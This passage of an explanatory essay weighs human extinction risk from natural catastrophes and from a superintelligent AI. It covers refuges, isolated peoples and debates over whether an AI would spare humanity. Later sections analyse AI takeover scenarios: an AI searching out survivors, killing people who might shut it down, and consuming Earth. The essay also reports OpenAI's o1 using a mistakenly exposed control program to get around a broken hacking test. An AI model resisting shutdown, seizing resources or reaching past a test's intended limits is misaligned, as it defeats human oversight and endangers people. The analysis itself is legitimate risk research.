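*Extinction of the human species* points out that to end humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People's efforts to understand the threat and respond would also have to fail. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people, about 800,000 would still be alive. Even a population of 5,000 would reach 8 billion in about 1,400 years if it grew by 1% a year. At 0.05% a year, which is closer to the pace before farming, it would take nearly 29,000 years.

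### What 200,000 years of survival show

Humanity has survived ice ages, epidemics and enormous volcanic eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to put an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity. If that chance had been high, the species would probably have disappeared long ago.

They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ* per year, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is exp(−*μt*), the same formula as for an isolated ant colony. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting from an earlier starting point gives lower upper limits on the risk.

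| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, from a fossil in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, for the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to only about 0.7% a century, and the real risk could be far smaller. But the table does not give the probability that a particular rate is correct, because that also depends on how plausible the rate was before anyone looked at the record.

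The last row has the same weakness as the argument from the survival of ants. *Homo* contained several species for much of those 2 million years, and the genus needed only one of them to survive. Fossils suggest that a single species is less secure. The median species in the human line lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

Only people whose ancestors survived can study this record, so it might exaggerate how safe humanity has been. To check, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that has to develop science before it can measure how long it has existed. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so their histories would be short. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In the version of the model where science arises by a single chance event, the limit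 weakened only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, however rare that event was.

The record would be nearly worthless if science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop. The paper calls that implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

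The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller since the record began. Nobody had nuclear weapons for almost all of those 200,000 years, so humanity's survival over that time can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of his odds would imply a risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, well above the limit for natural causes. Kennedy's odds were only an impression, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows how easily a new danger could exceed the old ones.

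Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as another danger that the record doesn't cover. People have no record of living beside a superintelligent AI, and a short one would rule out only very high risks. Even with a yearly extinction risk of about 20%, the same formula would give people a 10% chance of surviving for ten years.

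### How connection helps and harms

A crop failure in one region kills fewer people if ships can bring grain from another, but ships can also carry disease. Suppose instead that ten regions have no contact with each other, and each has a 30% chance of collapse in some crisis. On average three collapse, and the chance that all ten do is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose the regions are connected. Aid lowers each one's chance of collapse to 20%, but there is also a 5% chance that a failure spreads to all ten. On average only 2.4 regions collapse, but the chance that all ten collapse rises to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how trade and aid can save lives in most crises and still make the worst outcome more likely.

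After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815 and cooled the climate, only imports from Russia could avert famine in Europe, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). Trade also helps in normal years, when it supplies countries that have no fertiliser or medicine factories of their own. But if grain exporters ban sales abroad to protect their own people, importers run short and may impose bans of their own, spreading the shortage to more countries. Cities are particularly exposed because they need food from outside every day.

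Power failures can spread in a similar way. Farms, cold stores and factories depend on electricity, so a power cut lasting months could reduce the food supply far from the original fault. Jehn and colleagues list solar storms and coordinated cyber attacks among the possible causes. A volcano or war can also do great damage by closing a narrow route that carries much of the world's trade or communication.

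Modern travel weakens the protection that distance once gave against disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by more than 14 under their loosest limit on that risk, or by more than 870 under their strictest.

Jehn and colleagues looked for places that could withstand the whole range of global catastrophes. They narrowed 3,200 documents from a database search to 75, and specialists suggested another 77. The team considered disasters that darken the sky, disable infrastructure or spread disease, and counted a catastrophe as global if it killed at least 10% of humanity within months or years. They found no place that is resilient to all of these disasters. Australia did best, but it would still need continued trade and cooperation.

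A feature that helps in one disaster can hurt in another. Remote islands can keep out a disease, but many lack the factories to replace imported goods. Solar and wind power reduce a country's dependence on imported fuel, but they would produce less if smoke or volcanic gases blocked the sun.

The country findings are tentative. The team counted a feature even if only one document mentioned it once, and inferred some countries' resilience from their general characteristics. It compared countries partly by how often each came up, which favours places that researchers have already studied. The team describes its countries as illustrations rather than a ranking.

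The review is also about whether societies can function, which is a much higher standard than whether the species survives. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive. The risk of extinction could therefore be very low even though no country can withstand everything. If different kinds of disasters spare different places, living in a variety of places protects humanity in somewhat the same way that having a variety of species protects the ant family.

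### Islands as refuges

Some researchers have looked for refuges where people could survive a global catastrophe and later help others rebuild. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson focus on island nations, which can close their borders more easily than countries with land frontiers. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they proposed a way to rank these nations but did not establish how quickly each could close its border after a disease appeared elsewhere, and closing it a week too late might not protect people. They also suggested considering smaller units, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, and asking the inhabitants what they think of the idea.

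*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combined 14 global indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest at 0.71, ahead of New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. These scores are not probabilities of survival, and a different choice of indices could change them. Islands did relatively well in the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives the approach some support, although COVID-19 was far milder than a disease that could threaten the species.

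A nuclear winter is a different test, because border controls can't protect a country from it. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make crops fail in many countries. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson summarised their search for island nations that could get through one. They first assessed whether each island could grow enough food in severe conditions, then considered what else its society would need. Jehn and colleagues report that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again had the best prospects. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow far more food than they need but lack the industry to keep a modern economy running without trade. That would be a serious problem for rebuilding an industrial civilisation, but a much smaller one for the survival of the species.

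Location matters too. No country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, and the southern oceans would soften the drop in temperature. Large eruptions also seem to be less common in the Southern Hemisphere. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites a study of polar ice in which 39.8% of 1,850 eruptions were there. But Australia and New Zealand are neighbours with close economic ties, so they are less independent of each other than their separate scores suggest.

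An island is an independent copy of humanity only if it can manage without imports. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* applies a strict test to New Zealand by assuming that all trade stops, even with Australia, and leaving out food awaiting export because those stocks would soon run out. The country would also need fuel for farm machinery and medicine for the sick. When the University of Otago announced Boyd and Wilson's nuclear winter study, the researchers knew of no plan for such a catastrophe and didn't know whether anyone had considered how to ration supplies.

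*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* argues that the Earth's islands are so many and so different that at least one may well escape a catastrophe. If 300 islands each had only a 1% chance of surviving a disaster, and their chances were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one survived. But a shared shock, such as worldwide darkness, could reach all 300. The paper also considers adding underground bunkers and a base for nuclear submarines, which could stay hidden at sea.

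### Peoples who live apart

In some disasters, peoples who live with almost no outside contact are about as independent of everyone else as any part of humanity can be. They include the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands and dozens of groups in the Amazon. A collapse of world trade or a failure of every power grid might not affect them at all, and they could escape a pandemic if nobody brought the infection to them.

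Tasmania is evidence that a small population can last a long time alone. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and a few thousand Aboriginal people lived there without outside contact until Europeans arrived. Within a few decades of the first British settlement in 1803, violence and introduced diseases had killed most of the Aboriginal population, though their descendants live in Tasmania today. Isolation had kept them safe from troubles elsewhere for thousands of years, but it did not protect them from a stronger group that wanted their land.

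Isolated peoples also breathe the same air and depend on the same sun as everyone else. A nuclear winter could kill the plants and animals they eat, and many have little immunity to diseases common elsewhere. Their survival is independent of everyone else's when a danger spreads through trade or power lines, but not when it changes the climate everywhere. A superintelligent AI that wanted all the land would want theirs too, even if they had never traded with anyone.

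### Losing a species or losing a subgroup

In the comments on Grace's post about trading with ants, two readers argued about what people's treatment of other species implies for humanity. One thought ants were coping well with human activity, partly because their numbers in a Virginia yard had seemed steady for 30 years. This reader had also asked ChatGPT, which estimated 500 to 5,000 species extinctions a year and 10,000 to 20,000 newly discovered species.

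The other reader replied that new species don't make up for the loss of an existing one. If cockroaches or dogs replace people, the total amount of life may stay the same, but humanity has still lost everything. The first reader answered that many extinctions aren't comparable to the loss of all humans. Polar bears can breed with other bears, so some of their genes could survive even if polar bears died out, as Neanderthal DNA survives in people today. On this view, the human equivalent of losing polar bears would be the death of all white, blue-eyed people.

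The ChatGPT figures do not support the optimistic side. Newly discovered species already existed, so discoveries can't make up for extinctions. ChatGPT also credited its extinction estimate to the IUCN, whose own list is much shorter. In reply to Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025), another forum user pointed to the 927 species that the IUCN then classed as extinct since 1500. That list is incomplete and doesn't show how many species go extinct each year.

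The polar bear argument is partly right, because polar bears and brown bears occasionally mate in the wild and have fertile young, so polar bear genes could outlast the polar bear. But the two species have had largely separate histories for hundreds of thousands of years, and a few polar bear genes in brown bears would not preserve a white bear that hunts seals on the ice. Blue-eyed people have no such separate history. They often have children with people who have other eye colors, and many have brown-eyed siblings.

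The argument also doesn't fit many of the extinctions on record. At least 79 of the genera that Wiens and Saban counted as lost had only one species, so no close relative remained to carry its genes. The thylacine, a striped marsupial hunter that died out in Tasmania in the 20th century, was the last member of its family. Most other extinct species left relatives in the same genus, some of which may have been able to interbreed with them. But if humanity died out, no other species could carry on its genes, let alone its languages or knowledge.

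The first reader wondered whether the groups that died out completely, as humanity would, were mostly already in decline. The recorded extinctions aren't enough to tell. Genera with one species disappeared about six times as often as larger ones, but they would disappear more often even if every species faced the same risk, because a single extinction ends the genus.

The reader who found no comfort in replacement was right that new species do nothing for those that are disappearing. In Fiji, new ant species have arrived while most of the endemic ones have declined. But this reader's claim that people had wiped out "large swathes" of other species exaggerates the known losses. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900, or 1.8% of the 29,400 it evaluated. If the species now closest to extinction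 also disappeared by 2050, the total would reach 1,058, or 3.6%. A typical species has therefore not yet had a high chance of extinction.

### What people can do that ants can't

Unlike an ant colony in Hawking's valley, people would know from the plans or the machinery that a reservoir was coming. They could go to court, bargain for compensation, block the road or leave. China moved more than a million people to make way for the Three Gorges Dam, so they did not drown, though many lost their homes and land against their will.

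They survived because the builders warned them and there was somewhere else to live. An AI might hide its plans or act too quickly for people to respond, and bargaining works only if the AI keeps its promises. People also need phones, power and transport to organise a response, and a hostile AI could try to cut these off. Even so, these abilities should make people much harder than ants to destroy by accident.

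They could also give an AI a reason to destroy people on purpose. People might try to shut an AI down or build a rival to it, while ants pose no comparable threat to people. Some of Grace's readers thought that removing humans could be worth more to an AI than anything it might gain from trading with them. If so, an AI that had ignored people while they were harmless might attack them once they became a threat.

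People have treated some species that way. Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines from 1888 to 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. Hunting was probably not the only cause of the extinction, and by then thylacines survived only in Tasmania. Smallpox is a clearer example of deliberate eradication, and it shows that a wide range is much less protection when someone keeps looking. The virus had infected people on every inhabited continent, but health workers tracked down outbreaks and vaccinated people nearby until the last natural case in 1977. It now exists only in laboratories.

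Such campaigns can fail. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States tried to eradicate the red imported fire ant from its southern states by spreading poison from aircraft, but the ant survived. Queens could resettle treated ground, and the poison harmed so much other wildlife that the government eventually banned it. People can't start new settlements as quickly as fire ants start nests, and an AI might not care what else its methods killed.

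Repeated searching weakens the advantage of having many refuges. Suppose 20 groups of survivors are hiding, and each search has a 50% chance of finding each group still hidden. After *r* searches, the probability that a given group has been found is 1 − 0.5<sup>*r*</sup>, so the probability that all 20 have been found is (1 − 0.5<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>20</sup>. The table compares this with a weaker searcher that has a 10% chance of finding each group per search.

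| Number of searches | All 20 groups found, 50% chance per search | All 20 groups found, 10% chance per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a million | practically 0 |
| 5 | 53% | about 1 in 57 million |
| 10 | 98% | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 90% |

A disaster that strikes once at random would almost certainly miss at least one of the 20 groups, but an opponent that keeps searching will probably find them all, even if it searches badly. The calculation assumes that each search is independent of the others and that the survivors start no new groups. A refuge that no available method could detect would stay safe, and people who kept moving and splitting up might have better odds than those in the table.

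The AI would also need a reason to keep killing people. Once people had lost their factories and computers, a few thousand farmers or fishers could do it little harm, and hunting them might not be worth the effort. But their descendants could rebuild. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 survivors would become 5 million in about 700 years. An AI that planned that far ahead might decide to kill them while they were still few.

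## How far an AI's activity would reach

An AI could kill every human without hunting anyone if its ordinary work changed enough of the planet. How far that work reached would also determine whether an ant colony, a species or the whole ant family is the right comparison for humanity.

A reservoir like Hawking's would threaten one town, and even a chain of dams like the one on the Coosa would affect only a small part of humanity's range. If an AI's work dimmed sunlight or changed the temperature everywhere, it would disrupt all life at once, and having 14,000 species might no longer protect the ants.

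| What the AI's activity changes | Likely loss among ants | Likely loss among people |
|---|---|---|
| One valley | Every colony in the valley | Those who cannot leave |
| One river system or island group | Species that live nowhere else | A people or a small country |
| A continent | Thousands of species | Hundreds of millions of people or more |
| Sunlight, air or temperature everywhere | Possibly the whole family | Possibly everyone |

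The effect can be illustrated with the formula for a group's chance of dying out, *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *s* is the chance of a planet-wide shock, *q* is each species' chance of dying out from local and regional projects, and *n* is the number of species in the group. If *q* is 1% and *s* is 1 in 10,000, the ant family's risk is 0.01% and a single species' risk is about 1%, a hundred times as high. If *s* is 50% instead, the family's risk is 50% and the single species' risk is 50.5%. Whether humanity is more like a species or a family therefore matters a great deal if an AI's reach stays limited, but hardly at all if it is likely to cover the planet.

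### Why human activity has spared ants

People have already changed the whole planet to some extent. Their carbon emissions have warmed every continent, yet ants still live nearly everywhere.

Ants survive partly because people leave them plenty of room. Buildings and roads cover only a few per cent of the world's land. Farms cover far more, but many ants nest in pastures, field edges and gardens. A colony needs only a little soil and some food, and people grow much of the food that ants take from fields and kitchens.

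People also need roughly the same air, soil and climate as ants do. When a government protects a forest for its timber or water, or cuts emissions to spare its citizens from heatwaves, the ants benefit even if no official has thought about them. Temperature, rain and fertile soil are better examples of this shared need than oxygen, which people in online debates about ants sometimes give as the reason we keep forests. The atmosphere already holds enough oxygen to last for thousands of years.

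Ants may have survived partly because people were able to do so little. People who wanted ants gone often lacked the means, as the American campaign against the fire ant showed. People also haven't had a use for all the land that ants live on. Someone could cover every anthill with solar panels, but there are cheaper places to put them, and nobody makes that many. The wish to leave wild land alone is also fairly recent, and some twentieth-century planners wanted to clear the Amazon rainforest for crops.

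Better technology can reduce the number of animals people keep. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are there because some people like them. He thinks the number of cows might fall too if laboratories learn to grow meat.

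### Whether the same limits would apply to an AI

An AI would share some human needs at first. It would run on computers that people built, using electricity from power stations that people operate, and it could lose both if the economy collapsed. Once its own robots could run the mines, factories and power stations, it would no longer need people for that. Machines don't eat crops, and they could keep working in air that would poison us. A superintelligent AI would also presumably be better than people at clearing whatever was in its way. Of the reasons ants have survived, only having room to live could still apply to people, and that would depend on how much land and energy the AI wanted.

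Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, expect a superintelligent AI to want nearly everything, and they set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page of the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal. Another page, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, explains how this could begin. The AI starts out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes for other stars. Sparing the Earth would slow it down, and during the delay the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of its reach.

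Some defenders of the ants-survive argument doubt that an AI would compete with people. They say an AI vastly more intelligent than us might use energy sources that people don't use or have never heard of, much as a solar panel on a roof takes nothing from the ants below. Leaving things as they are usually takes less effort than replacing them, and better technology might let the AI use only the few places it needed. It might even find people useful, since millions of years of evolution have improved our senses.

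Critics ask what these other sources of energy would be. The known large sources include sunlight, which plants need, and nuclear fusion, whose waste heat would warm the planet if an AI used it on Earth on a vast scale. More powerful technology has also tended to do more damage. Drilling for oil, for example, does more than chopping wood. Even an AI that took only the most concentrated fuels could ruin modern farming and transport. One critic guessed that 90% of people would then starve, but gave no calculation.

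They also argue that leaving things alone makes economic sense only until someone finds a better use for them. One of them assumed that an AI economy would grow by at least 33% a year. At 33%, an economy that started at $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, would reach a dollar for every atom in the Earth in about 290 years. The growth rate is a guess, and no real economy could grow that fast for so long. But an economy that did so for even part of that time would have uses for a lot of land that isn't worth disturbing today.

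Nobody knows what physics a superintelligence might discover, as the defenders say, but a new source of energy would spare people only if the AI also stopped using the old ones. Soares similarly argues that an AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth, and would gain by harvesting the biosphere as long as it got out more energy than it put in. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. If it is right, the AI could get the same energy from ten days of sunlight, so the gain would be very small.

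All of this assumes that an AI would keep seeking more energy instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. His example is o1, OpenAI's 2024 model. In a hacking test, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the secret text o1 was supposed to find.

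That is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because the task was over once o1 had the text. Yudkowsky's more general argument is that training may leave an AI with many different goals. If more energy always helped even slightly with just one of them, the AI would have a reason to collect all of the Sun's output. A lazy AI might also build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done. And if there were several powerful AI systems, a single one that wanted to expand could be enough unless the others stopped it.

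### How far today's data centres are from planetary scale

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres' share was about 1.7%. AI's share was smaller, because data centres also do a great deal of other work.

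Data centres use an average of 55 GW of power. The Earth absorbs about 120 million GW of sunlight, more than two million times as much, so data centres' power use would have to double about 21 times to match it.

| Doublings from 2025 | Average power | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 GW | All data centres in 2025 |
| 6 | 3,500 GW | The world's electricity use in 2025 |
| 14 | 900,000 GW | 0.75% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs |
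| 18 | 14 million GW | 12% of that sunlight |
| 21 | 115 million GW | Nearly all of it |
| 53 | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> GW | Slightly more than the Sun's entire output |

People would be in trouble well before the 21st doubling. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If the power came from fusion or another source that added to the Sun's heat, the planet would warm by about half a degree after 14 doublings and by about 7°C after 18. This simple estimate leaves out knock-on effects such as melting ice. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but they would take up land. If solar farms produced an average of 10 watts per square metre, 15 doublings would require more than all the land on Earth.

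How long 21 doublings would take depends on the growth rate. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in the year before, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 21 doublings would take about 93 years. The agency's newer World Energy Outlook 2026 projects that consumption will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). If each doubling took five years, all 21 would take about a century.

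Some parts of the industry are growing much faster. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 GW. At that pace, the sites would reach 120 million GW in about 14 years. But they will have only about 50 GW when finished, and the agency expects shortages of chips and power equipment to hold the industry back. An AI whose robots could build more robots might not face the same shortages for long. If its power use doubled every year, it would reach 120 million GW in 21 years.

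A different starting figure changes little. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026) gives the capacity of the world's data centres as about 120 GW, more than twice their average use. Even if they all ran constantly at full capacity, they would still be about 20 doublings away.

### What each side makes of Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that could work in space might build a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Some optimists think the solar system is so big that a superintelligence with this ability would leave the Earth alone.

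The Earth receives only about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The planet has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. It catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*r*<sup>2</sup>, out of all the light that crosses a sphere of area 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>, so the fraction is *r*<sup>2</sup>/4*d*<sup>2</sup>, or about 4.5 in 10 billion. The book's supplement also gives this as 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high.

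Yudkowsky uses the same fraction to argue that the size of the solar system won't save us. If Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, the same share of his fortune is about $77. He could easily send that to a stranger who asked, but he has no reason to. A superintelligence that left the Earth its sunlight would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would do this only if it cared about something that lives here.

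People might offer to pay the AI for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if a cookie were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Like some of Grace's readers, Yudkowsky thinks the AI would gain more by using the light itself.

The book's supplement makes the same argument about ants. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone provides it. The supplement estimates that keeping 8 billion people alive, at 100 watts each, takes 800 GW. That counts only the energy in their food. Crops typically store 1% or less of the sunlight that falls on them, so growing the food would take at least 80,000 GW of light, which is less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

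Ants do well without our sugar because they still have their other food. A full Dyson swarm, however, would take away the sunlight people already receive, so people would survive only if the AI made an exception for them.

The exception might also use more than 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the AI would have to work to keep a gap lined up with the planet, and heat from the collectors could still make the Earth too hot. The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth, because light reaches us from the whole face of the Sun. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would be about 860,000 kilometres across and let out about 1 part in 70,000 of the Sun's light. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth, but even without them, an AI that wanted to make the exception would lose little.

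### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks such a small sacrifice gives people a real chance. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes his view that an AI could plausibly be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing people would be a delay while the AI kept the Earth livable, which he expects to be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more on causes such as protecting the environment.

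Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He worries most about AI systems fighting one another. Waiting a few days would make almost no difference in the long run, but it could mean losing a war, so an AI at war might not wait for people to get out of the way.

Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have already seized nearly all power. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that they would have such a motive and that it would be enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. A slight motive might fail if the AI systems were impatient, were racing one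 another, or never got around to such a minor task.

After also allowing for stronger motives, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth would cause human extinction at 15%. Including extinction from killing during the takeover or from a deliberate wish to kill people brings his total to about 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average, because many could die even if humanity survived. He calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as a summary of his opinion.

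The motive might come from some concern for people that an AI picked up during training, or from the hope of a reward from someone else who cared about humans, such as an alien civilisation it met later. Greenblatt also includes deals between parties that never communicate, in which each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, and thought most of that chance came from possible trade with aliens.

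Another reader, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents may buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Suppose an AI has a billion galaxies and has to give up one of them to save humanity. If it values each galaxy at 1 and humanity's survival at 0.5, it would let people die, even though it would still have 999,999,999 galaxies after saving them. An AI that cared less about each extra galaxy would decide differently. For example, if the value it placed on its galaxies rose with the natural logarithm of their number, losing one would lower that value by only about a billionth, which is far less than 0.5, so it would save humanity.

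Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up a tiny share of its resources however rich it became. He thinks people often behave like this, since hardly anyone would kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The critic answered that this may describe people but does not fit AI systems trained by trial and reward well. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would care enough on its own to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people, from about 25% to 35%.

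Soares thinks that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a tiny bit. Its concern would have to last as it became more capable and reconsidered its goals, and he believes that ensuring this is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Even if the concern lasted, the AI might prefer improved imitations of people, just as people who set out to protect nature might redesign it to suit their own tastes.

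Soares also thinks that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to guard against their building a rival superintelligence. Others reply that an AI with a whole solar system's resources could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. That reply is less convincing early on, when the AI would have fewer resources and people would be a greater danger to it.

Despite their differences, Greenblatt agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that everyone would die if AI systems had nearly all the power and no motive to keep people alive. He expects that this would probably happen as a by-product of industrial growth. The ants-survive argument draws hope from the fact that ants have survived beside people who mostly don't care about them. Greenblatt's hope depends instead on an AI treating people better than most people treat ants, or on someone else giving it an incentive to do so.

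Even then, the AI might not save the rest of life on Earth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take fewer resources than preserving the planet, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them in a shelter and boil the oceans. Humanity would then survive a catastrophe that killed all the ants outside.
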